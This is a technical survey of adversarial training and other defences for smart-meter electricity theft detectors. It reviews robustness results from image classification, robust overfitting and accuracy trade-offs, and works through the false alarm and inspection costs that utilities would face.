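A perturbation budget depends on a measure of size, and robustness under one measure may not carry over to another. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of change. The first changes any number of pixel values by up to 4/255 each. The second may change a few values a lot, as long as all the changes add up to no more than 2000/255. The third rotates the image by up to 30 degrees and shifts it by up to three pixels.

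A network trained only on small changes was 71.0% accurate against them. The table shows the results when the attacker could choose between two kinds of change for each image.

| Network trained on | Small or concentrated changes | Small changes or rotations and shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| Both kinds, using every sample | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Both kinds, using only the strongest sample for each image | 61.1% | 65.7% |

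Training on both kinds recovers most of the loss. A network trained only on concentrated changes was 66.2% accurate against them. That was the weaker of the two networks trained on one kind, and the joint network's 61.1% is about five points lower. The gap is similar for rotations. The follow-up *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) warns that these accuracies might fall if the attacks restarted from several random points, though Tramèr and Boneh describe using 20 restarts on CIFAR-10.

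An attacker can also combine two kinds of change in one image, using part of the budget for each. Mixing small changes with rotations lowered the joint network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing small changes with concentrated ones lowered it less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

Tramèr and Boneh proved that in some cases no classifier can resist both kinds of attack. In their simplest example, the label is +1 or −1, and each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and many weak ones. Each weak feature averages η in one class and −η in the other, where η is small compared with the random noise. An attacker who may change every value by 2η can shift the weak features' averages to those of the wrong class, but can't reverse the strong feature. If the attacker's changes may instead add up to 2, reversing the strong feature uses the whole allowance and leaves the weak ones unchanged.

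Suppose the strong clue now points to +1 and the weak clues to −1. The input could be a +1 example after the first attack or a −1 example after the second. Because the two look the same, a classifier that gets one right must get the other wrong, so its average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than guessing.

This proof relies on attacks against both classes. If only thieves alter their data, a detector can stop either attack used alone by requiring both the strong clue and the weak ones to look honest. This causes some false alarms, because honest days sometimes fail one of the checks by chance. The availability of this defense is another reason to alter only the theft rows in training.

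### A whole day of invented readings

A budget of 0.1 kWh per reading excludes many attacks a thief could make. The earlier customer with six readings used 0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 1.4 and 0.8 kWh. If the thief moves the first two readings to the end of the day, the total stays at 3.6 kWh, but the bill under the time-of-day tariff falls from 87 cents to 60. One reading changes by 1.2 kWh, twelve times the budget. Like a shifted image, the altered day keeps its shape but differs greatly from the original value by value.

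A thief who controls the meter can also invent a whole day of readings. Suppose a household uses 30 kWh a day, and its detector was trained on days halved to 15 kWh, with each of the 48 readings then moved by up to 0.1 kWh. The training samples therefore total between 10.2 and 19.8 kWh. An invented day of 3 kWh lies far outside that range, as does a day copied from a small flat. The detector may still flag such days, but the training doesn't guarantee it. Even a change in timing can matter. Madabhushi and Dewri found that ramp attacks got past forecasters that had resisted constant surges.

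To cover more kinds of attack, a developer can make several samples from each theft day, such as one with small changes, one with shifted hours and one with invented readings, then train on the one the detector rates least likely to be theft. The time spent making samples grows in proportion to the number of kinds of sample.

Training on several kinds of attack can also produce gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network against gradient attacks limited by three different measures of change. It seemed robust to these attacks, but its accuracy fell to 52% under attacks that don't use gradients. The network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are zero, so small changes to them had no effect on the output. Larger changes could cross the threshold, but there was no gradient to show an attacker which pixels to change. A theft detector could likewise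 learn to ignore small values if many meter readings are near zero, so the test should include a search without gradients for each kind of attack.

### Unrealistic samples and realistic attacks

Gradient attacks take little compute, but their samples may break rules that a real attacker has to follow. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on such samples protects against realistic attacks, and found that the answer differed between text, network traffic and malware.

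For text, the unrealistic attack replaced characters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly". The realistic attack replaced words with synonyms, and the table shows accuracy under this attack.

| Network trained on | Film reviews | Offensive tweets | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 5.5% | 11.6% | 16.1% |
| Misspelled text | 9.3% | 19.2% | 17.3% |
| Text with synonyms | 17.7% | 43.2% | 26.1% |

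Training on misspellings helped a little, and training four times as long on new ones brought no further improvement. Training on one synonym attack also helped against a different synonym attack, so the developers only needed to predict the general kind of attack.

Botnet detectors look for traffic from networks of hijacked computers. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained them on projected gradient descent (PGD) samples, none of which obeyed the rules of real network traffic. Accuracy against a realistic attack nevertheless rose to 100% on all three datasets, from 0%, 70.8% and 84.9%. Gradient masking could have contributed to these perfect scores, because the realistic attack also follows gradients. On one dataset, the detector was also barely better than chance at telling ordinary botnet traffic from normal traffic, and a poor detector can catch every attack if it flags enough traffic of both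 kinds.

In malware detection, the unrealistic samples failed to protect against the realistic attack, as in *How to Train your Antivirus*.

Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the differences to the direction and size of the changes. They measured direction with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For botnets, the average similarity between realistic and unrealistic changes was 0.88 to 0.97. For malware, the unrealistic changes pointed in other directions and were much smaller. Similarity was also about 0.9 for the two text datasets they analysed, yet training on misspellings gave only partial protection there, so direction isn't the whole explanation. The misspelled samples were bunched together, while the synonym samples covered more of the space around the decision boundary.

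The same comparison can be made for the earlier toy detector with two readings. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changed the readings by (0.5, 0.5), while reaching the cheapest row that passes the detector took a change of (−1, 1), which is at right angles to the FGSM change. By this measure, training on FGSM samples would prepare the detector poorly for a thief who looks for the lowest bill.

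Realistic attacks in the study took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per sample as unrealistic ones, partly because altered malware still has to run. Altered meter readings only have to follow much simpler rules. Setting negative values to zero and checking the bill takes almost no time, so a theft detector's developer has little reason to train on samples that break these rules.

### An intrusion detector for smart grids

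In *ADVIS-G*, Acharya, Al Sardy and colleagues (2026) tested defences for a detector of cyberattacks on smart-grid networks. The detector converts sessions of network traffic into images and classifies them. Its macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results, was above 0.96 on unaltered data. An iterative gradient attack lowered it to 0.5. Adversarial training raised it to 0.7, and an auto-encoder that tries to remove the attacker's changes before classification raised it to 0.92.

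These results suggest that filtering the input could work better than adversarial training alone, but the abstract doesn't mention an adaptive attack on the filter. It also lists only three attacks, all from the same family, which are FGSM, the basic iterative method and a version of that method with momentum. All three make small changes to pixels, and a changed pixel may not correspond to valid network traffic. The study therefore adds little evidence about unfamiliar attacks, and its figures for intrusion detection shouldn't be applied to electricity theft.

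### Robust overfitting

A detector can also fail against a familiar attack when the customers are new. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that, after a certain point, more adversarial training makes a network better at resisting attacks on its training images but worse at resisting attacks on test images. They called this robust overfitting. In ordinary deep learning, longer training rarely reduces accuracy on new data much, so developers often train for as long as they can.

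The table compares the lowest test error under attack reached during training with the error at the end of training. SVHN is a set of house number photographs. The attacks use a budget of 8/255, except on ImageNet, where it is 4/255.

| Dataset | Lowest error under attack | Error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
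| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Robust overfitting differs from the catastrophic overfitting of single-step training in that it is gradual, also affects PGD training, and leaves the network robust on its training data.

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. With it, ordinary PGD training matched the 43.4% error reported for TRADES, a newer method that balances accuracy on clean and altered images. Rice and colleagues selected the best version of the model on the test set, so the exact figures are slightly optimistic. They also tried penalties on large weights and several ways of varying the training images, but none alone did better than stopping early. Adding unlabelled images sometimes did, though the results varied widely from one pass through the data to the next.

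A theft detector should be validated and tested on households outside the training set. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Electricity Theft Detection with Dynamic Billing and Load Monitoring* (2020) describes a detector trained on about a million daily records and tested on another 257,241. All the records came from the same 200 Irish meters, so a test like this might not reveal robust overfitting to those households.

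### Why robust learning can need more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a case simple enough to calculate. There are two equally common classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and an example is

*x* = *y*θ* + noise

where θ* is a list of *d* average values, and the noise has the same standard deviation σ in every position. For a concrete case, suppose each example has 10,000 values, all the averages in θ* are 1, and σ is 6.

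The learner trains on one labelled example, using *w* = *yx* as its weights, and classifies a new example by the sign of *w*·*x*. Each weight is the correct value, 1, plus noise of about 6, so a single weight is almost useless. Over 10,000 values, however, the correct parts add up to a score of about 10,000 in the right direction, while the noise mostly cancels and typically moves the score by only about 3,650. The classifier therefore gets about 0.3% of new examples wrong.

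If an attacker can change each value by up to 0.25, the best attack moves every value against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by 0.25 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The noise doesn't cancel out in that sum, and it makes the average absolute weight about 4.85. The attack therefore lowers the score by about 12,100, which is more than the 10,000 the classifier relied on, and the error rate rises to about 70%.

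One example was enough for ordinary accuracy, but robustness takes about five. More examples help because averaging them reduces the noise in the weights. The error under attack is about 30% with two examples, about 3% with four, and below 1% with five.

The difference grows with the number of values, *d*. Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow in proportion to the fourth root of *d*, so that one example still suffices for ordinary accuracy. The number needed for robustness then grows roughly in proportion to ε²√*d*, where ε is the attacker's budget for each value. They also proved that, for any learning method, the expected error under attack stays close to 50% with fewer than about ε²√*d*/log *d* examples, up to a constant factor.

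A CIFAR-10 image has 64 times as many values as a day of half-hourly readings, so by this rule an image classifier needs about eight times as much data as a theft detector for the same ε. This is mildly encouraging for theft detection, but the calculation assumes a budget much smaller than the typical difference between the classes, and a thief who invents a whole day's readings has no such limit.

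The same study found a large gap between robustness on training and test data for real images. A network trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 resisted almost every attack on its training images but was only 47% accurate on attacked test images. It was about 87% accurate on unaltered test images, so robustness generalised much worse than ordinary accuracy. The gap was small on MNIST, where nearly all pixels are black or white. Schmidt and colleagues showed that a simple threshold can remove small changes to such data, so robustness doesn't require many more training examples. Thresholds of this kind later caused the gradient masking that Tramèr and Boneh found, so a defence that is easy to learn against one attack can hinder defence against another.

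### Extra and synthetic data

One remedy is to collect more real data. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a billion-parameter network that reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet after training on about a billion images, but few problems have that much data.

Developers can instead generate extra training data with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic images by removing the noise step by step. They can train one on the original dataset, generate millions of new labelled images and include them in adversarial training. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call this arguably the most effective approach to robust overfitting so far. They improved it by also training the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal representations.

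In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues measured the benefit of adding generated training images on CIFAR-10, using a pool of 50 million. With real images only, their network was 56.9% accurate under a 40-step PGD attack and 77.2% accurate on unaltered images. When 90% of the training images were generated, accuracy was 73.8% under attack and 94.4% on unaltered images. They also kept the last version of each network instead of stopping early, which suggests that the generated images had removed much of the robust overfitting.

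The generator in this kind of training is trained on no additional real images, so its benefit probably comes from variety. It produces plausible images between and around the real ones, which makes memorising individual examples less useful. This seems worth trying on meter readings too. A generator trained on honest days could produce new honest days, and the usual functions and attacks could turn some of them into simulated theft. However, it could not be relied on to produce the habits of customers missing from its training data.

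### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2026

The table shows the progress of these methods on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The figures come from RobustBench, except for those of Wu and colleagues, whose network is not on that leaderboard.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Rice and colleagues, with early stopping | 85.34% | 53.42% |
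| MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The 74.97% appears to be the highest published result that no stronger attack has lowered. The network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), trained on 300 million synthetic images, ranks first on the leaderboard. MeanSparse, which adds a processing step to that network, first scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack using a smooth approximation of the added step then lowered the score to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still gives the older figure as the best result.

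Robust accuracy has therefore risen by about 31 points since Mądry and colleagues' work, but very small changes still cause errors on roughly a quarter of the images. The 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks in Bunzel's comparison all date from 2024 or earlier. The figures also cover only one measure of change. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a "multi-norm worst-case gap" averaging 23.5 points for ten robust networks, presumably the accuracy they lose when the attacker may choose among several measures.

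Larger networks and more data are unlikely to close the gap soon. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from networks of different sizes and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching even that level with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading graphics processors. In a small study, people were also only about 90% accurate on the attacked images, because some changes had made the original label wrong. For example, an image labeled "horse" is a poor test of a classifier if people no longer see a horse in it. Similarly, a day labeled "theft" is a poor test of a theft detector if the altered readings no longer lower the bill.

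### When honest customers change

Customers' consumption patterns can also change without any attack. Solar panels may cut a household's draw from the grid to zero for several hours, which looks like the theft function that reports zeros for a period. A new tariff may lead people to run appliances at night, which looks like a thief moving readings to cheaper hours.

A change in a customer's consumption can also hide theft. Suppose a household that uses 30 kWh a day buys an electric car and charges it for four hours a day at 7 kW, which raises its daily consumption to 58 kWh. If the owner then hides half of that, the meter reports 29 kWh, almost the same as before. A detector that flags unusually low totals would miss the theft.

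Adversarial training may make a detector more likely to flag honest customers whose consumption changes, because it often moves the boundary closer to honest readings. In the earlier example with four readings, a household whose total fell from 3.6 to 3.3 kWh because of new solar panels would pass the original detector but not the hardened one.

Schmidt and colleagues' proof applies here too. The attack they use to prove their lower bound makes the same change to every example in a class, without adapting to the classifier. A shift in all customers' habits could in principle do the same damage, but only if it were in a particularly harmful direction.

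There is little evidence on how well theft detectors perform under such shifts. A search found no studies that trained a theft detector on one dataset and tested it on another. Studies that use several datasets may still treat each one separately. For example, *A Novel DDPM-based Ensemble Approach for Energy Theft Detection in Smart Grids* (2023) describes tests on two datasets, each with its own training and test portions. In one dataset, the data for four customers came only from January and February 2014, so tests on those customers couldn't show how the detector would perform in summer.

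One obstacle is that, according to *Electricity Theft Detection with self-attention* (2020), the vast majority of electricity distributors don't share consumption data, for privacy and security reasons. The public datasets are also hard to combine. A detector built for the 48 daily readings in the Irish data can't use the Chinese data, which has one reading a day.

Field results suggest that the problem deserves attention. *Understanding Electricity-Theft Behavior via Multi-Source Data* (2020) reports that several data-driven models used by State Grid staff in Zhejiang, China, caught none of the province's electricity thieves in 2018. A newer detector led to 20 inspections, which found three thieves and six more customers whom staff strongly suspected. The sample is small, and three thieves in 20 inspections is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 38%. The paper also doesn't establish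 why the older models failed.

The newer detector also used the weather and the area's losses, meaning electricity that no meter there accounted for. It gave high scores to customers who used little electricity in hot weather while losses were unusually high. This information could help with both changing habits and evasion, because hot weather is a reason to expect higher consumption and the losses serve the same purpose as a neighbourhood meter.

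A developer with only one dataset can still test for some of these failures. Training on the earlier months and testing on the later ones shows the effect of time. Leaving every home with electric heating out of the training data, then testing on those homes, shows how the detector performs on an unfamiliar group.

False alarms need to be counted separately for each group of customers, because the overall rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose a utility has 10,000 honest customers, and its detector flags 5% of the 9,000 without solar panels but 40% of the 1,000 with them. The overall false alarm rate is 8.5%, yet customers with solar panels, a tenth of the total, receive nearly half of the 850 false alarms. Retraining on recent data from honest customers with panels should help, provided someone has checked that the data doesn't include thieves who have been gradually lowering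 their readings.

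## Lost accuracy, false alarms and the other defences

Adversarially trained image classifiers usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary classifiers do. If a theft detector lost accuracy in the same way, some of the extra mistakes would be false alarms about honest customers, and the utility would have to weigh them against the attacks that the training stops.

### Accurate clues that an attacker can reverse

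*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Its design is close to that of Tramèr and Boneh's proof, with a label of +1 or −1, one strong clue and many weak ones that average η or −η. Here the strong clue equals the label 95% of the time, and the noise in each weak clue has a standard deviation of 1.

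Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues and η is 0.03. A single weak clue points to the correct label 51% of the time. The average of all of them has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and it gives the right label 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training therefore produces a classifier that relies mostly on the weak clues.

An attacker who can change every value by 0.06 shifts the average of the weak clues from 0.03 to −0.03, and that average then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The attacker can't reverse the strong clue, because that takes a change of more than 1. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is therefore 95% accurate with or without the attack.

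Mixing the clues doesn't avoid the trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ in this problem, so 99% ordinary accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy, and 96% allows at most 76%. The strong clue is wrong in 5% of ordinary examples, where it usually conflicts with the weak ones. A classifier with 1% error can follow the strong clue in at most a fifth of those conflicts. After the attack, the 95% of examples with a correct strong clue look like those conflicts, so the classifier gets at most a fifth of them right, or 19% of all examples.

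More data doesn't resolve the conflict between accuracy and robustness, because even a classifier that knows the exact distribution faces it. However, Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were very few training images, especially on MNIST. The benefit shrank as they added data and eventually became a loss.

A theft detector that adds up many faint irregularities in a day's readings resembles the classifier that averages weak clues. A thief who knows the gradients can reverse the irregularities without adding much to the bill. The day's total is a stronger clue because the thief has to pay for every kilowatt-hour that makes it look more normal. But a detector that relies on the total will also flag honest customers who use little electricity.

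### Classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict when the classes are well separated. They call data *r*-separated if any two inputs with different labels are at least 2*r* apart. In the problem above, the classes overlap because the noise can produce any values under either label.

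For separated data, they give a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and robust to changes of size *r*. It takes the sign of

*f*(*x*) = (distance from *x* to the − class − distance from *x* to the + class) / 2*r*

For a genuine + input, the distance to the + class is zero and the distance to the − class is at least 2*r*, so *f* is at least 1. An attack of size *r* changes each distance by at most *r*, so it lowers *f* by at most 1 and can't make it negative.

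Yang and colleagues then measured the distances between images in real datasets, defining distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images with different labels was 0.212 apart, nearly seven times the usual attack budget of 0.031. In SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the closest such pair was 0.094 apart after they removed three faulty images.

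Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained networks still lost accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 93.8% and training with projected gradient descent (PGD) reached 83.5%. The PGD-trained network was 99.8% accurate on its own training images, so Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to poor generalisation rather than to a conflict in the data between accuracy and robustness. On SVHN, adding dropout to PGD training raised clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%, but clean accuracy remained below the 96.7% of the best ordinarily trained network.

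*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) stresses that a robust classifier can exist even when training cannot find it. Yang and colleagues' classifier requires knowledge of every input that could belong to each class.

For meter readings, the argument fails at an earlier step, because readings that a thief has scaled down can look exactly like a smaller household's honest use. A detector that uses only the readings must therefore make some trade-off between missed theft and false alarms, with or without adversarial training.

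### Setting the balance with TRADES

PGD training has no direct setting for how much accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced one with their method TRADES. They split the error under attack into two parts: the inputs that the model already gets wrong, and the inputs that it gets right but that lie close enough to the boundary for an attack to push them over. TRADES has a term for each:

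minimise over θ: E [ *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + (1/λ) · max over *x*′ of *L*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′)) ]

Here *L* is the cross-entropy loss and *x*′ is any version of *x* within the budget. The first term is the loss on the unaltered input. The second compares the model's outputs for the unaltered and altered inputs. The developer sets the weight 1/λ, which many papers call β.

Suppose a detector gives a theft row a 90% probability of theft, and an attack lowers this to 60%. The first term is 0.105 and the second, before weighting, is 0.551. With a weight of 1, the total loss is 0.66. With a weight of 6, it is 3.41, nearly all of it from the disagreement between the two outputs.

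The attack starts from the original input plus a tiny random change, because the gradient of the second term is zero at the input itself. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results for different values of the weight, using a small network on CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.031 and a 20-step attack.

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
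| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.4 increases robust accuracy by 15 points and lowers clean accuracy by 3.4 points. Raising it from 3 to 5 increases robust accuracy by only one point and lowers clean accuracy by 2.1 points. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, clean accuracy falls by just a quarter of a point across the whole range of weights.

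A very high weight on robustness favours a useless classifier. In an artificial problem from Zhang and colleagues, the classifier with no ordinary errors fails on every attacked input, while one that always gives the same answer is wrong only half the time. A theft detector that flagged every customer would be robust in the same way, so the developer should choose both the weight and the stopping point at a fixed false alarm rate.

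The second term should normally cover only theft rows, as in other adversarial training for theft classifiers. It needs no labels, so a developer could compute it on a utility's large stock of unlabelled readings. But most of those readings come from honest customers, so the term would mainly train the detector not to raise false alarms when somebody alters those readings.

### The accuracy gap in recent image classifiers

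Papers on robust models rarely report the accuracy of an ordinary network of the same design. Bunzel filled in the missing figures for 186 models. Where an exact match was available, the robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The CIFAR-100 average is based on only ten models.

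The gap is smaller for the best models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks in the comparison averaged 93.65% accuracy on unaltered images, 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier. Wu and colleagues' newer network reached 95.76%, 3.7 points below that classifier and about level with a standard ordinary network's 96%. It needed millions of generated images to do so.

Training for more robustness can lower clean accuracy by much more than it raises accuracy under attack. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) gives CIFAR-10 results for a training method called ReBAT. Using a larger perturbation budget late in training lowered clean accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.7% to 50.9%.

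### Inspections

A small drop in a detector's accuracy can add tens of thousands of false alarms. Suppose a utility has a million customers, 1% of them thieves, and a detector that catches 95% of the thieves with a 5% false alarm rate. It flags 9,500 thieves and 49,500 honest customers, so 16% of its alarms are correct. If adversarial training raises the false alarm rate to 8%, accuracy falls only from 95% to 92%, but the detector flags 79,200 honest customers and only 11% of its alarms are correct.

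If the utility can afford 10,000 inspections and picks flagged customers at random, it now finds about 1,070 thieves instead of 1,610. Raising the threshold would improve this. If that brought the false alarm rate back to 5% and lowered the detection rate to 88%, for example, the detector would flag 700 fewer thieves, but 15% of its alarms would be correct.

Whether adversarial training is worth the false alarms it causes depends on how many thieves attack the detector. As a hypothetical example, suppose the ordinary detector catches 20% of the thieves who attack it and the hardened one catches 80%, while both catch 95% of the other thieves.

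| Thieves who attack the detector | Ordinary detector, 5% false alarms | Hardened detector, 8% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500 caught, 16.1% of alarms correct | 9,500 caught, 10.7% correct |
| One in ten | 8,750 caught, 15.0% correct | 9,350 caught, 10.6% correct |
| All | 2,000 caught, 3.9% correct | 8,000 caught, 9.2% correct |

When one thief in ten attacks the detector, the hardened detector raises about 50 additional false alarms for each additional thief it catches. When all thieves attack, it raises about five. Its alarms are more reliable than the ordinary detector's if more than about 54% of thieves attack. There is no published field data on the real share, which could rise quickly if somebody sold a tool for generating readings that evade detection.

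### Computing time

Zhang and colleagues say adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training. Takiddin and colleagues trained their largest detector in two hours, so ten-step adversarial training would take about 22 hours on the same hardware.

Choosing the settings takes longer than the final training run. Takiddin and colleagues tuned the number of layers, the optimiser and other settings one at a time, testing 27 options. At two hours per run with ordinary training, that search takes just over two days. With adversarial training in every run, it would take 25 days. A developer could do most of the search with ordinary training and use adversarial training only on the best few candidates, although the best settings may differ between the two.

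An adversarially trained detector runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size, whereas several of the other defences add computation each time the detector classifies a customer.

### Distillation

Li and colleagues tried to protect their theft detectors with defensive distillation, in which a second network learns from the first one's probabilities. The method divides the network's scores by a "temperature" *T*, which they set to 100, before turning them into probabilities.

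If *z* is the theft score minus the normal score, the probability of theft during training is 1/(1 + e^(−*z*/*T*)). To reach 99.3% with *T* = 100, *z* must be about 500. Developers normally set *T* back to 1 when they use the network, and a *z* of 500 then gives a probability so close to 100% that the gradient of the loss rounds to zero. This masks the gradient without removing the network's weak points.

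Carlini and Wagner broke distillation in 2016, four years before Li and colleagues used it. Their attacks use the network's raw scores instead of the probabilities computed from them, and fooled distilled image classifiers every time. Samples crafted to make an undistilled network misclassify them with high confidence also fooled distilled networks.

Li and colleagues' results were mixed even without such attacks. The recurrent network's false alarm rate stayed low, at 2.5%. The best evasion rate for black-box samples from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) fell from 94% at 3.6 kWh a day to 72% at 4.6 kWh. But about 70% of rows from Li and colleagues' own iterative attack still evaded the network at under 4 kWh. The feed-forward network resisted attacks much better than before, but its false alarm rate rose from 10% to 16.3%, so some of the gain may come from flagging more rows of every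 kind.

### Sequential and parallel ensembles

Takiddin and colleagues built a detector from three kinds of network in series. An auto-encoder reconstructs the day's readings, recurrent layers extract patterns over time from the reconstruction, and a fully connected layer prepares the output for classification. The strongest attack in their test was a version of the basic iterative method in which the step size for each reading depends on the average of that reading and its four neighbours. With 15% of the test data adversarial, the combined detector's detection rate fell from 95.7% to 90.1%. The rates of the four separate detectors they compared it with fell by 17 to 23 percentage points.

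Since most of the test data was not adversarial, these losses understate how often the attack worked. If half the rows were theft, and all the adversarial samples were among them, the combined detector caught about 77% of the adversarial samples and the others caught 14% to 36%. That is still a large advantage, but the combined detector also has more layers than the others, and the study doesn't separate the effect of size from that of the sequence.

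The false alarm rate is harder to explain. It rose from 2.3% to 7.9% for the combined detector and from 5.2% to 23.2% for the auto-encoder alone. A thief's readings shouldn't change how the detector classifies anyone else's, so the attack may have altered honest customers' readings too, or some adversarial samples may have been labelled as honest in the test. If the code follows the reversed sign in the paper's gradient formula, the adversarial samples were also weaker than they should have been.

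In a follow-up, *Detection of Electricity Theft False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grids*, Takiddin, Ismail and Serpedin mixed simple theft, evasion and poisoning in equal parts. When these made up half of the data, the combined detector caught 87.6% of malicious rows with 11.2% false alarms. The best of the separate detectors caught 71.3% with 28.9% false alarms. A rise in false alarms makes sense here because poisoning damages the training. At a false alarm rate of 11.2%, the utility with a million customers would accuse about 111,000 honest ones.

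*Clustering and Ensemble Based Approach for Securing Electricity Theft Detectors*, by Elgarhy, Badr and colleagues, instead uses a separate set of different models for each group of similar customers. The models in a set run in parallel and classify the same readings.

The parallel models help only if they have different weaknesses. Suppose each of three detectors misses 20% of adversarial samples and the majority decides. If their misses are independent, the majority misses 10.4%. If the same samples evade all three, it misses 20%, no better than a single detector. An attacker can look for samples that evade all three by training several substitute models and attacking them together.

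Elgarhy and colleagues report better robustness and better ordinary accuracy than the "benchmark defenses", but their abstract gives no figures.

### Detection from explanations

*XAI-Based Accurate Anomaly Detector That Is Robust Against Black-Box Evasion Attacks* also groups customers, then trains on explanations of the readings instead of the readings. These explanations are Shapley values, a concept from game theory. A reading's Shapley value is the average change in a model's output when that reading joins each possible set of the other readings. In the earlier detector with four readings, the theft score falls by 1 for every extra kilowatt-hour, so a reading 0.4 kWh below its average has a Shapley value of 0.4.

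The system calculates 48 such values for each day. An auto-encoder compresses them, and a one-class support vector machine checks whether the result falls within a boundary it has learned around normal data. This last step sets its own threshold, so the developer doesn't need theft samples to choose one.

The defence kept the detection rate above 92% in every customer group under five attacks, all made against substitute networks. The worst of these attacks had cut the rate to under 47% without the defence. The experiment used 200 Irish customers and only the simplest kind of theft, which multiplies every reading by the same fraction. It also added the grouping and the explanations together, so either might be responsible for most of the improvement.

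The attacker in this experiment didn't know that the detector used explanations. An informed thief would look for readings whose explanations also seem normal. The paper cites ADV2, an attack on image classifiers that already controls both the classification and its explanation, and lists a test with a fully informed attacker as future work.

### The graphon network

Aboelmagd, Traina and colleagues, in *Transferrable Graphon-Based Detection of Adversarial Samples in Power Grid Networks*, studied false measurements in a transmission grid, not theft by customers. Their detector learns how measurements at connected substations are related. A graphon is a function that gives the strength or probability of a connection between any two points in a network, and one graphon can generate many grids of different sizes. They start training on a simulated grid with 600 nodes and carry the learned weights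 over to larger ones, up to 2,000 nodes.

On the largest grid, the graphon network detected 98.2% of simple attacks and 96.5% of adversarial ones. Aboelmagd and colleagues report losses of 1–2% for this network and an average of 9–10% for other models. Most of that difference comes from models that ignore the grid's connections, such as decision trees. An ordinary graph network lost 3.3 points on the largest grid. On the smallest, it and the graphon network both lost 1.9.

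The adversarial samples in the test set also carry the label "benign". If Aboelmagd and colleagues used that label for scoring, flagging an adversarial sample counted as a false alarm, and the figures don't measure resistance to evasion. The idea of using physical connections is still relevant to detecting theft, because a thief controls one meter but not its neighbours.

### Comparing customers' meters with the feeder

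The simplest use of those connections is the neighbourhood meter that Jokar's system relies on. The difference between the electricity the feeder supplies and the total the customers' meters report should equal the losses in the lines. If the utility compares the two every half-hour, it also detects the reversal attack. The comparison reveals a thief who wires an appliance around the meter, too.

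The check can't identify the thief, and it can miss small thefts because the utility can only estimate line losses. If 100 homes use 3,000 kWh a day and the estimate could be off by 2% of that, two average homes could report zero use without creating a clear gap. A thief with access to a neighbour's meter could also add the hidden consumption to the neighbour's bill.

The feeder check may be most useful for reducing false alarms. Suppose the million customers are on feeders of 100, the thieves are spread at random, and the utility acts on an alarm only if the feeder shows a gap between the electricity supplied and the electricity metered. 63% of honest customers would still share a feeder with a thief, so a check that always worked would cut the hardened detector's false alarms from 79,200 to about 49,900. The share of correct alarms would rise from 11% back to 16%, or to 41% with a check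 meter for every 20 customers. Real checks would do less well, because they miss small thefts.

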